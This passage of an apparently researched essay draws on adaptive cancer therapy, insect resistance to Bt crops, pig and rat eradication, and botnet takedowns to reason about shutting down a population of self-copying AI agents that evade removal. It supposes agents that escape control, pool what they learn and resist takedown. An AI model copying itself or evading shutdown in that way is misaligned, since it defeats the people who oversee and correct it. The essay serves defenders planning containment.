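Adaptive therapy, the version of containment that Gatenby and colleagues proposed for cancer, has also been tested in patients. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) first reported a pilot trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*. The patients had cancer that had spread and kept growing even though treatment had cut their testosterone. They took abiraterone, which stops tumours from making their own testosterone. With standard dosing, the drug fails after a median of about 16.5 months.

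The doctors tracked each tumour by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood that rises and falls with the amount of cancer. They stopped the drug when PSA had dropped by more than half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level. During the pause, susceptible cells were supposed to grow back and compete with the resistant ones.

The longer follow-up, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, compared 17 men on this schedule with 16 who took the drug continuously:

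| Outcome | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still without progression | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy did better with about half as much of the drug. They spent 46% of their time in the trial without it.

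These differences are large, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to treatments. They drew the comparison group from the hospital's records of men who met the entry conditions but had chosen standard treatment. The groups were similar in age, PSA level and earlier treatment, but may have differed in other ways, such as general health or how closely doctors watched them. A few unusual patients can also shift a median when each group has fewer than 20. Hitesh Mistry later raised three concerns about the 2017 report's analysis and reporting, and the team replied in *Response to Mistry* (2021).

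Larger randomised trials had already tested intermittent hormone therapy, in which patients also take breaks. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that they found little or no difference from continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the breaks came too late. In one trial, patients first received eight months of continuous treatment and could pause only if their PSA had fallen into the normal range. In the team's simulations, that long first phase left almost no susceptible cells to compete with the resistant ones. Another trial used fixed eight-month intervals, which the simulations suggest were too long.

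This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developers of adaptive therapy and relies on their model. If it is right, a campaign that first removed nearly every ordinary agent and then tolerated the rest would lose the competition that makes containment work and leave the evasive copies running.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the men whose cancer progressed would have done better if doctors had stopped the drug promptly once PSA had halved. Small delays matter even with a blood test that tracks the whole tumour every four to six weeks. Defenders have no such test for a hidden population of agents, so they could not know when to pause or resume a shutdown campaign.

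Even supporters of adaptive therapy propose it only when a cure is not achievable. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* states this condition when it extends the approach to an earlier stage of prostate cancer. The corresponding condition for a takedown would be that defenders have no realistic way to remove every copy.

The ANZadapt trial randomly assigns men to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. The cancer research group ANZUP lists the trial as in follow-up. It began in November 2022 with a planned 168 participants, about five times as many as the Florida comparison, according to BiotechHunter's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on its main outcome in November 2027.

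## Field records from insect-resistant crops and animal eradication

Farmers began growing Bt crops in 1996 and have since planted them on a cumulative 1.8 billion hectares. Several governments required refuges, so the crops became a large, unplanned test of whether people can keep using a killing method without selecting for resistance to it. The results depended heavily on whether farmers planted the refuges and whether insects inherited resistance as the refuge strategy assumed.

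### Thirty years of resistance records

Entomologists call resistance "practical" when it has evolved in the field and made a Bt crop noticeably worse at controlling a pest. They count one case for each combination of pest species, Bt toxin and country. According to Tabashnik and Carriere, there were 3 cases in 2005 and 16 in 2016. The number had reached 26 by 2020. In *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt*, Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2026) report at least 35 cases, in 11 species and eight countries.

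The count of resistance cases partly reflects how widely farmers grow these crops and how many toxins the crops now contain, since one pest in one country can account for several cases. It also leaves out the populations that stayed susceptible. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) lists 80 monitored cases, including 30 of practical resistance. Modellers had warned in 1997 that pests might evolve resistance in as little as three years. Bruce Tabashnik, an entomologist at the University of Arizona, has co-written many of the studies and reviews on this subject, so much of the interpretation comes from one research group.

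The European corn borer was long the best evidence for combining a high dose with refuges. It showed no practical resistance for more than 20 years, until Smith, Farhan and Schaafsma (2019), in *Practical Resistance of Ostrinia nubilalis*, found resistance to one toxin in Nova Scotia, Canada.

### One moth in three countries

The pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat cotton seeds, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, compared its record in the three countries that grow the most cotton:

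| Place | Refuges in practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, United States | Over 25% of cotton was non-Bt every year from 1996 to 2005 | No practical resistance, then eradication |
| Yangtze River Valley, China | 13% of cotton was non-Bt in 2007–2009, and more from 2010 | A small rise in resistance, then a return to susceptibility |
| India | Many farmers did not plant the required 20% | Resistance to one toxin by 2008 and to two by 2015 |

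Conditions in Arizona were close to those the models require. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that Bt cotton killed virtually all susceptible larvae there, that resistance was fully recessive, and that farmers complied with the refuge rules on 70% to 100% of Bt fields, depending on the region. The insect was hard to manage because it has five generations a year in Arizona and feeds on little besides cotton, so few susceptible moths could come from other plants.

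Fabrick and colleagues compared resistant insects from all three countries to test whether India's moths had a genetic advantage in evolving resistance, since the species probably originated in or near India and could be more varied there. Mutations in the same two genes accounted for resistance to the two toxins, whether the insects had evolved it in a laboratory or in Indian fields. They conclude that management made the difference. Three countries are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the shared genes weaken the main rival explanation.

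China's recovery was accidental. Between 2010 and 2015, many farmers in the Yangtze valley switched to seed from second-generation crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton because it cost less and yielded more. *Hybridizing transgenic Bt cotton with non-Bt cotton* explains that about a quarter of the plants grown from such seed make no toxin. Each field therefore contained its own refuge, without any legal requirement or enforcement. India legally required refuges but still had widespread resistance.

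### The South African stem borer

*Busseola fusca*, a moth whose larvae bore into maize stems, evolved resistance to Bt maize in South Africa within about eight years. The government approved the maize in 1997, and farmers reported severe damage in the 2004/2005 season. By 2012, there were resistant populations throughout the country's maize-growing region.

Bouwer (2020), in *A Framework for Effective Bt Maize IRM Programs*, found weaknesses in nearly every part of the plan. Only 7.7% of the farmers who planted Bt maize in 1998 planted the legally required refuge. To count as a high dose, a plant should preferably contain 25 to 50 times the amount of toxin that kills 99% of the target insects. Bouwer, who had served on South Africa's regulatory committees, knew of no evidence that the maize met this standard for *Busseola fusca*. Up to 2% of larvae had survived on the maize in field trials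 before its launch. Companies had taken the strategy from plans designed for pests in other countries.

Full compliance might not have been enough, because the resistance turned out to be dominant. Campagne, Kruger and colleagues (2013), in *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca*, crossed resistant South African moths with susceptible ones from Kenya and raised the larvae on maize stems:

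| Parents | Larvae surviving on Bt maize | Larvae surviving on ordinary maize |
|---|---|---|
| Both susceptible | 0% of 120 | 24% of 120 |
| One resistant, one susceptible | 38% of 60 | 13% of 30 |
| Both resistant | 25% of 195 | 26% of 183 |

A true high dose would have killed at least 95% of the mixed offspring, but they survived at least as well as the offspring of two resistant parents. The exact figures are uncertain because only two of the eleven mixed pairs produced enough viable eggs, and the two populations came from countries thousands of kilometres apart. Those problems can't explain the large difference from the susceptible larvae, which all died within two weeks. Campagne, Kruger and colleagues cite a simple model in which, with resistance this dominant, the crop's protection would last ten years only if about 55% of the land were refuge. South African farmers could choose between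 an unsprayed refuge of 5% and a sprayed one of 20%, and almost all chose 5%.

The response came late and addressed the wrong problem. The seed company trained farmers and checked fields, and by 2013/2014 about 75% of them planted a refuge of the correct size. The share of planted area with complaints fell from 2.5% to 1.8% in one year. Bouwer considers this a success, but farmers were also spraying damaged fields with insecticide, and resistance had already spread across the region. He points out that dominant resistance makes spraying more important than refuges. Nobody had published measurements of how susceptible the insects were before the launch, so experts argued over whether the first reports of damage reflected resistance or natural variation.

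The same argument could arise over a takedown. If defenders do not record how well a removal method works on a sample of agents before using it widely, they will have trouble telling whether the population has become more evasive or always included some agents that were hard to remove.

### Refuges against dominant resistance in China

The best evidence that refuges can slow resistance even when it is dominant comes from northern China, where the pest is the cotton bollworm, which eats many crops besides cotton. According to Solar Daily, researchers estimated in 2014 that those other crops had delayed resistance about as much as a 56% refuge of ordinary cotton would have. They also warned that if trends continued, more than half of the region's bollworms would be resistant within a few years.

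Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, followed one dominant resistance mutation for 15 years at sites across six provinces. Its share of gene copies rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016, then stayed there until 2020. The area under cotton fell by 78% between 2010 and 2019, mainly because of labour costs, low prices and policies that favoured maize. Plants without Bt toxin made up an average of 66% of the bollworm's effective habitat until 2015, and 85% from 2016 to 2019.

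The researchers used a genetic model to test whether refuges could explain the halt. The model predicted that the mutation would exceed 75% by 2007 if refuges had no effect, and by 2009 if only ordinary cotton counted as a refuge. If all the non-Bt crops counted, it predicted 13% in 2020, close to the observed 10%. Changes in insecticide spraying did not match the timing of the halt.

Farmers made the change for their own reasons, not as part of an experiment, so something else could have changed at the same time. The halt may also be temporary, because the mutation's share among larvae that survived a test dose of toxin kept rising, from 40% in 2016 to 50% in 2020. Still, a model with mostly measured inputs reproduced both the rapid rise and the plateau, which is strong evidence by the standards of field studies.

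The resistance mutation stalled because it harmed insects on plants without toxin, which made up 85% of the habitat. On those plants, insects with two copies of the mutation did 36% worse than susceptible ones. This selection against resistance was weaker than the selection for it on Bt cotton, but it acted over a much larger area, so the two roughly balanced. The refuges did not work in the textbook way, because many offspring of resistant and susceptible parents survived on Bt cotton.

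This kind of balance does not require mating, so in principle it could also hold back evasive agents that copy themselves more slowly than ordinary ones. But defenders would have to leave most of the agents running. A refuge of 66% slowed the Chinese mutation, but it still became 100 times as common in ten years, and stopping the rise took a refuge of 85%. The larger refuges in China also had drawbacks, including more moths, more damage and more spraying on other crops.

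### A second toxin that arrives too late

Seed companies responded to resistance by putting two or more toxins in the same plant. But the first toxin had often begun to fail in the field before companies added the second, so the insects effectively faced only one.

Cotton in Australia and the United States shows the difference that timing can make. Australian growers planted cotton with one toxin from 1996 to 2003, with refuges of at least 70%. In 2004 they switched completely to two-toxin cotton, while their two bollworm species were still susceptible to both toxins. In the United States the minimum refuge was 4%, and a related bollworm was resistant to the first toxin by 2002. American growers began planting two-toxin cotton in 2003 but kept growing one-toxin cotton beside it until 2010, which gave the insects eight years to adapt to the toxins one at a time. The first two toxins still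 worked in Australia when growers added a third, but they no longer did in the United States. The Australian insects remained susceptible to all three, according to Tabashnik, while Wang and colleagues report early signs of American resistance to the third.

The United States and Australia also differed in which Bt crops they grew, not just in refuge size and timing. American farmers grow Bt maize on a huge scale as well as Bt cotton, so the same insects are exposed to similar toxins on both crops. Cotton is Australia's only Bt crop.

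South Africa replaced its failed maize with a variety containing two toxins. Strydom, Erasmus and colleagues (2024) tested the toxins separately in *Incipient resistance of the African maize stemborer, Busseola fusca*. One killed no significant number of larvae from any population, including a susceptible one, so the new maize had relied on a single toxin from the start. In three places where farmers had reported damage, 75% to 91% of larvae survived a week on the new maize's leaves, compared with less than 10% elsewhere.

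The same problem can affect a method that works differently. Some maize now combines Bt toxins with RNA interference, which switches off a gene that corn rootworms (beetle larvae) need. Tabashnik and Carrière found more damage to this maize where rootworms were already resistant to Bt. In the Technology Networks article *Cornworms Are Becoming Resistant to Pest Control*, Tabashnik said the technology might last a much shorter time than farmers expected.

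Two toxins can also be independent on average but not in every population. Wang and colleagues bred five strains of bollworm that resisted the newest toxin and tested them against five older ones. They found no consistent effect overall, but individual results ranged from 17 times as susceptible to 65 times as resistant as ordinary insects. Some of that resistance may have come from earlier exposure in the field. Defenders planning a takedown therefore need to test each method alone, against copies from the current population, before they treat two methods as independent.

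### Eradicating the pink bollworm

All the refuge programmes accepted that the pest would survive. They aimed to keep the crop effective by maintaining a supply of susceptible insects. In the United States, cotton growers eventually decided to eradicate the pink bollworm instead, and had to give up the refuges to do so.

The pink bollworm, a moth, had been in the United States since 1917. From 1968, a containment programme released sterile moths every season over cotton in California's San Joaquin Valley. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* reports that this kept the pest from establishing itself there for more than 20 years. Elsewhere it still cost the cotton industry about $32 million a year. An eradication programme began in parts of Texas, New Mexico and northern Mexico in 2001 and then moved west. From 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed Arizona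 farmers to plant Bt cotton without refuges.

Sterile moths served one purpose of a refuge by mating with the rare resistant survivors, but these matings left no offspring for the crop to kill. Unlike a refuge, sterile moths also do not produce new pests every generation.

From 2006 to 2014 the programme released 11.4 billion sterile moths in Arizona. Aircraft or crews returned to each field two or three times a week from April to October, releasing about 400 moths per hectare per week in Bt cotton and ten times as many in the remaining ordinary cotton, where wild moths could still breed. In simulations, Tabashnik and colleagues (2021) found that Bt cotton and sterile moths reinforced each other.

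Releasing sterile moths becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks, while searching for the last larvae becomes harder. If a field with 1,000 wild moths receives 6,000 sterile ones that compete equally well for mates, about one in seven matings by wild moths will be fertile. If Bt cotton first kills 90% of the wild moths, the same release reduces that to about one in 61.

Inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018, and the Department of Agriculture declared the moth eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States in 2018. The sample alone could not prove absence, because even if the bolls were chosen at random, up to about one boll in 29,000 could still have been infested. Insecticide use on cotton fell by 82%, and growers saved $192 million from 2014 to 2019.

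Delaying resistance and eradicating a pest call for different measurements. A programme to delay resistance tracks the share of insects that are resistant, and can succeed while millions of pests remain. An eradication programme tracks the number of survivors, and resistance matters only if it keeps some insects alive. Giving up refuges was a gamble that made sense only because the programme's managers expected to eradicate the pest. If the sterile moths had failed, Arizona would have had almost nothing left to slow resistance.

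Ten years of refuges helped make eradication possible by keeping Bt cotton lethal until the programme was ready to use it at full strength. A campaign against AI agents could hardly leave them running that long, but it could save its best method until its other methods are ready.

The programme also had an unusually easy target, because the pink bollworm depends almost entirely on cotton and treating that one crop reached nearly the whole population. The Chinese cotton bollworm, which can live on maize and many other plants, would have escaped the same treatment. A shutdown campaign against agents would have a similar advantage if every copy needed something that defenders could reach.

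### Wild pigs and what survivors learn

The moths became harder to kill because resistant ones survived and bred. Individual mammals can also learn to avoid capture. Wild pigs live in groups, usually of sows and their young. A pig that escapes a trap or sees it close on others may avoid traps from then on, and the young that feed alongside it can pick up the habit.

Trappers therefore try to catch a whole group at once. They leave food in a large open pen for days or weeks, watch by camera until every member of the group goes in to eat, and then drop the gate. For the same reason, shooters often hold their fire if they expect some of the group to escape.

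Trapping whole groups of pigs leaves fewer survivors that may have learned about the trap than removing the same number of pigs from across all the groups. Suppose there are ten groups of ten pigs. If a crew catches eight pigs from every group, the twenty that remain have all had a chance to learn about the trap. If the crew catches eight whole groups instead, twenty pigs still remain, but they have never seen a trap, so the crew can use the same method on them.

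Much of the support for this practice comes from field experience, where learning is hard to separate from selection. Pigs that avoid a trap may already have been the shyest before it arrived. If shyness is partly inherited, trapping will also breed warier pigs, though far more slowly than pigs can learn to be wary. Researchers could tell learning from selection by testing pigs from groups that had never encountered a trap, or young raised away from wary adults.

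Crews can also change methods before the surviving animals learn enough to seriously hinder the work. On Santa Cruz Island in California, hunters removed about 5,000 pigs in 2005 and 2006. They divided the island into fenced zones and worked through them with traps, then from helicopters, then on foot with dogs. Near the end, they used radio-collared pigs, which sought out other pigs and led the hunters to the last ones.

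What one pig learns spreads only to pigs that can watch and follow it. Agents that pool what they learn, as the copies of the Toronto worm did, can do so at any distance, so the natural "group" might be all the copies that exchange messages.

### Rats on islands

Campaigns to eradicate rats from islands extend the case for targeting whole groups to the whole population. Every rat must be at risk, the campaign must kill rats faster than they breed, and no new rats may arrive. A single surviving pregnant female can repopulate the island.

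Helicopters usually spread poisoned bait in overlapping strips so that every rat has some within its home range, including on cliffs and in other places people cannot reach. Crews prefer a season when rats are hungry and not breeding. The usual poisons prevent blood from clotting and take several days to kill. The delay is useful because rats tend to avoid a new food if they feel ill soon after eating it, and with a slow poison they can eat a fatal amount before they feel any effect.

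Conservation workers have cleared rats from hundreds of islands in this way, and most attempts have succeeded. New Zealand removed them from Campbell Island in 2001, and South Georgia in the South Atlantic was free of rats by 2018. Failures have been more common on tropical islands, where rats may breed all year and have plenty of other food. Teams commonly wait about two years before declaring success because a few survivors can go unnoticed for months.

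It can be hard to tell why some animals survive an eradication campaign. In 2011, helicopters spread poison bait on Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, and killed nearly all of its tens of thousands of rats. Someone saw a live rat the following year, and the population recovered. Geneticists compared rats from before and after the operation, ruled out new arrivals, and estimated that only about 60 to 80 rats had survived. Tests found no sign that the survivors resisted the poison. Most likely, they never ate enough of it, perhaps because fruit was unusually plentiful at the time.

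Rats elsewhere have evolved inherited resistance to the older anticoagulant poisons, so killing them requires a different poison. Rats can also learn to avoid a bait that has made them ill, in which case the next operation needs a different bait or a long enough wait for a generation that has never tasted the old one. On Henderson, the survivors seem to have been neither resistant nor wary, so the same poison could work if the next operation reached every rat.

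## Case histories of worm and botnet takedowns

Researchers collect copies of malware as it spreads, so they can compare the version running before a takedown with the next one to appear. They can see what changed, but they can rarely tell why it changed.

If a botnet comes back harder to remove, the cause may be selection among versions already running, deliberate adaptation by its operators, or an upgrade they had planned anyway, since many criminal groups update their software constantly. The timing of the change can help distinguish these explanations, as can its content. A change that undoes exactly what the defenders did is more likely than a general improvement to be a response to the takedown.

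### Conficker and its daily web addresses

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows. The Conficker worm began to exploit the flaw on 21 November and had infected at least a million computers by late December, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security.

Every day, each infected machine generated a new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could regain contact by registering any one of them, but defenders who had generated the same list could register them first. The security firm FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet that had lost its command servers. FireEye held the addresses for about two weeks, until it ran short of money, and the operators then took the botnet back without having to change anything.

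A group of companies, researchers and address registries worked together against Conficker, and most registrars charged nothing. When the group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had registered every address the worm would generate for the next ten days. Four days later a new version appeared that could accept updates without visiting any of the addresses. Researchers soon found another version, usually called C. Machines infected with it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under about 110 endings from 1 April, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Many of the endings were country codes, so defenders needed help from registries worldwide. Machines with version C could also pass updates directly to one another.

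Each of these machines tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, or 1%, so a single address that defenders missed would reach about 1% of the machines that day. Under the old scheme, it could have reached all of them. But defenders now had far more addresses to cover, and if they missed 100, or 0.2% of the list, about 63% of the machines would try at least one of them.

The defenders had already made two such mistakes with the shorter list. On 10 and 17 March they failed to register an address, and more of the old machines upgraded to version C, nearly a million in all. On 1 April, the day the press had been waiting for, the group blocked the new addresses and nothing happened. About a week later, the author sent version C machines an update through their direct connections. It installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, then removed itself on 3 May. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and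 Review* notes that the direct connections between machines stayed in place afterwards. When the Rendon Group finished its study in 2010, it had found no sign that the author had used them again.

Version C looks like directed adaptation. It generated 200 times as many addresses as the defenders had been blocking, and it added a way around the blocking. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, also describes the worm's revisions as meant to resist eradication. The worm's author clearly followed security research closely, since a version released in December 2008 used an encryption method published barely two months earlier. Some defenders suspected that the author was reading their mailing list, which had at least 300 members by late March.

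Parts of the change may have other explanations. The December version had already improved on the first before the defenders organised, so some upgrades would probably have come anyway. Four days is very little time to write and release a new version, so the author may have started some weeks earlier, when researchers began registering addresses one by one. Some defenders thought the 50,000 addresses were a decoy to exhaust them and that the direct connections were the real improvement.

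Version C, the more evasive version, did not displace the older ones. The number of internet addresses with version C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while the older versions held at about 6 million. Version C had lost the ability to infect new machines. Defenders had stopped the author from instructing the older versions but had not brought down their reproduction number, so they kept spreading. Members of the group told The Rendon Group that their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, but nobody publicly identified the author.

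### ZeroAccess: two takedowns in one year

The operators of ZeroAccess made money from click fraud, or faking clicks on paid advertisements. Its infected machines passed software and instructions directly to one another in a peer-to-peer network, so defenders had no single command server to seize. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) note that some operators had redesigned their botnets this way because central servers were easy targets.

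In March 2013 the security company Symantec began studying a weakness in the ZeroAccess botnet that it could use to draw infected machines into a sinkhole. It was still testing its plan on 29 June when the botnet's operators sent out an update that fixed the weakness. Symantec's *Grappling ZeroAccess botnet* suggests that a research report published in May, which discussed the weakness, may have prompted the update. That report was probably the study by Rossow and colleagues. If it did prompt the update, the operators adapted to a publication before anyone had attacked them.

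The botnet consisted of two separate networks, and the update had reached only one. Symantec decided to start sinkholing the other at once. *Lessons learned* (Gibb, 2013) reports that an average of 58.7% of that network's roughly 800,000 machines were in the sinkhole during the first full week. Symantec could not sinkhole the updated network. If that network also had about 800,000 machines, its share of the machines that the operators still controlled rose from about half to about 70%.

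Of these cases, this one comes closest to selection between existing variants. Two versions were running, the takedown worked on only one, and the other became more common as a result. But the operators had deliberately written the more resistant version about two weeks before the takedown. They could also have updated the weaker network at any time, which would have made the mix left by the takedown irrelevant.

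On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and European police targeted 18 servers that sent infected machines instructions on which advertisements to click, but left the botnet's peer-to-peer network alone. Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at Dell SecureWorks, pointed out in Krebs on Security's *Europol, Microsoft Kneecap Click-Fraud Botnet* (2013) that the operators could easily use that network to restart the fraud, and they did so within hours.

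The police had expected this and were watching. According to Help Net Security's *ZeroAccess botnet down for good?*, Germany's federal police quickly tracked down the replacement servers. The operators then sent out one more update, which stopped the fraud and contained the words "WHITE FLAG". In *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag*, Microsoft lawyer Richard Boscovich concluded that the operators had abandoned the botnet, but added that Microsoft had never expected to eliminate it completely.

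Researchers working with the security company Damballa doubted that the takedown had succeeded. They calculated that 62% of the infrastructure was still usable, as quoted in IT Pro's *Microsoft ZeroAccess botnet crooks raise white flag*. The operators restarted the fraud through the peer-to-peer network on 21 March 2014, according to *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014). Their new program could no longer hijack people's searches, the kind of fraud that advertising networks had found hardest to detect.

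The botnet came back but didn't grow. Dell SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click-fraud activity after six-month break* counted 55,208 internet addresses in January 2015, compared with an estimated 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. The two figures come from different methods, but the decline is far too large to be explained by that difference. The operators had not tried to infect new machines since the takedown, so the network shrank as people cleaned or replaced their computers. It is not known why the operators stopped trying to expand it. The police pursuit of their replacement servers may have persuaded them that it was too risky, or the fraud may have stopped being profitable.

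### GameOver Zeus and a takedown of every layer

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and, at its height in 2012 and 2013, controlled between 500,000 and a million computers, according to Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*. It was a peer-to-peer version of the Zeus malware that appeared in September 2011, after security companies had learned to block the original's command servers. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, by Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, describes the new design as an apparent effort to withstand this blocking.

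Defenders then tried and failed more than once to take over the new network. Two people who helped plan the successful operation explained why in an interview with Krebs on Security (2014). In the first attempt, the defenders did not know about a layer of selected infected machines that relayed commands and stolen data, so the operators kept control through it. After each attempt, the operators studied what the defenders had done and published, and strengthened the botnet. Their account is better evidence of directed adaptation than dates alone, since it comes from people who watched the code change over two and a half years. But they were describing their own opponents, and they gave few details that others could check.

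One of the two planners said the operators had sometimes overreacted and added features that the defenders later used against them.

The operation began on 7 May 2014, when Ukrainian authorities, working with the FBI, seized and copied important command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk (Department of Justice, 2014). Sealed criminal charges against the Russian hacker Evgeniy Bogachev followed on 19 May, and civil court orders on 28 May. Defenders then took over the ordinary infected machines and the relay machines together. They also blocked a reserve channel, a weekly list of 1,000 web addresses that infected machines would try if the rest of the network failed. One of the planners told Krebs on Security that attacks on such networks were pointless unless they also dealt with the reserve channel.

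In July the Department of Justice told a court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers communicated only with a server under the department's control. As internet providers and owners cleaned infected machines, the number still infected fell from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. The operators did not fight back, which surprised the planners.

A successor appeared on 10 July, about six weeks after the takeover. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* reports that it arrived by spam and had no connection to the old machines, which the authorities still controlled. The successor relied on central servers and a daily list of 1,000 web addresses. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* explains that researchers could register some of these addresses themselves and used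 them to estimate how many machines the operators had infected.

Researchers using a sinkhole counted 127 victims of the new GameOver Zeus botnet in mid-July and 429 on 21 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GameOver Zeus Variant Begins Exponential Botnet Build*. The count doubled about every four days, although it depended on which addresses the researchers held. At that pace the new botnet would have matched the old one's 200,000 machines in about five more weeks, but it never came close to that size.

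The redesign was directed adaptation, but it made the botnet less resilient. The operators abandoned the peer-to-peer network that had taken defenders years of work, perhaps because they no longer trusted it or because central servers were quicker to set up. They had reseeded the botnet from their own copy of the software, rather than rebuilding it from evasive bots that survived the takeover.

ZeroAccess and GameOver Zeus are useful to compare because both were peer-to-peer botnets and their takedowns were six months apart. After the December 2013 takedown of ZeroAccess, its operators could still reach almost every infected machine and send out a new version within hours. The operators of GameOver Zeus lost that access and had to infect each machine again. The comparison is imperfect because the leader of GameOver Zeus also faced public criminal charges, which may have slowed him down.

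### TrickBot and the return of Emotet

TrickBot began in 2016 as banking malware and had infected more than a million machines by 2020, when criminals often used it to deliver ransomware. In late September 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, someone sent infected machines a false configuration that cut them off from their command servers. The *Washington Post* attributed this to US Cyber Command. In October, Microsoft obtained a court order against the servers.

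Microsoft first identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The other seven were infected household and office devices, which took longer to deal with. The operators brought 59 new servers online, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one of those. By 18 October they had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%.

That 94% overstates how much of TrickBot they had removed, because servers are cheap to replace and the operators were still free and still had their infected machines. The two actions were also weeks apart, so the first warned the operators. In November, researchers at the security company Bitdefender found a new version that checked a digital signature before accepting an update. They thought this was probably meant to prevent another takedown. That is plausible, because signatures make it harder for outsiders to send the machines false instructions. But signed updates were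 already common in botnets, so TrickBot's programmers may have intended to add them anyway.

US authorities arrested one of TrickBot's programmers in Miami in February 2021, and South Korea later extradited another. The rest of the group kept working and shut TrickBot down itself in early 2022, after moving to newer malware.

Emotet was a botnet that spread by email, and its operators rented out access to the machines it infected. In January 2021 police in eight countries jointly took over its servers across all three of the networks into which the operators had divided it. The US Department of Justice put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million over roughly the previous nine months. Ukrainian police arrested two people who had helped to run the servers. The police also used Emotet's own update channel to replace the malware with a harmless version, which removed itself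 on 25 April. Another botnet, TrickBot, later helped to bring Emotet back.

The Emotet takedown was about as complete as a takedown can be, and Emotet was gone for almost ten months. In mid-November 2021, machines infected with TrickBot began installing it again. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines.

The new Emotet encrypted its communications differently and accepted more kinds of commands. Ordinary development could have produced both changes in ten months, and neither would have stopped the police from seizing the servers again, so there is little reason to regard them as a response to the takedown. No variant had survived the clean-up in large numbers either. The botnet returned because people still had its source code and could install it on machines already infected by a different botnet, which had been only partly dismantled the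 year before. A takedown that considers only one population can miss another that could reseed it.

### Glupteba's reserve channel

In December 2021, Google disrupted Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers that stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and sold access to victims' internet connections. Google and its partners took down command servers and closed more than a thousand Google accounts used by the operators. Google also sued two Russian men, but neither was arrested.

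If the botnet's usual servers disappeared, infected machines could look up the address of a new one in the public record of Bitcoin transactions, which no company or court can erase. Google warned on the day of the announcement that the operators would probably use this backup to regain control.

Google later reported that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. But the security company Nozomi Networks, which traced the activity through Bitcoin's transaction record, reported that a new campaign began in June 2022. Compared with the 2021 campaign, it used ten times as many servers hidden in Tor, a network that conceals a server's location.

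The operators had prepared for a takedown in advance. Researchers had described the Bitcoin channel in 2019, more than two years before Google acted. Every copy already had this reserve channel, so the takedown could not have selected for copies that had it. The larger number of hidden servers is more likely to be a response to the takedown, though an expanding criminal group might have added them anyway.

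### Qakbot, DanaBot and Operation Endgame

In August 2023 the FBI took over the Qakbot botnet and cleaned the infected machines, as police had done with Emotet. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and sent infected machines a program that removed the malware. It had identified more than 700,000 infected computers. It also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but made no arrests.

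In December 2023, about three and a half months after the FBI's takedown of Qakbot, Microsoft reported a small email campaign carrying a version of the malware it had not seen before. The new version had updated encryption and ran on newer kinds of Windows systems. These changes look more like routine maintenance than a response to the takedown, and Qakbot remained far smaller than before.

The people behind Qakbot adapted more than the software did. When US prosecutors charged the alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, in May 2025, they said his group had switched to flooding company employees with unwanted email and then tricking them into giving access to the network, which did not require a botnet. The takedown may not have caused the switch. Researchers at Cisco Talos had linked people involved in Qakbot to a separate ransomware campaign that began in early August 2023, some weeks before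 the FBI acted, so the group may already have been spreading its risks.

Gallyamov's indictment coincided with a phase of Operation Endgame, a series of coordinated actions that European and North American police began in 2024. They targeted many of the services that criminals use to first get into computers, rather than one botnet at a time. This was a sensible response to what had happened with Emotet, since a criminal group that loses only one such service can rent another. In May 2025, police took down about 300 servers and 650 web domains in a few days and issued 20 arrest warrants. Their targets included DanaBot, which had infected more than 300,000 computers, and a new version of Qakbot. US prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, but the main suspects were in Russia.

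DanaBot had returned by November 2025, when the security company Zscaler described a new version that used both ordinary and Tor-hidden servers. Earlier versions had already used Tor as a backup, so the design may not have been a response to the takedown.

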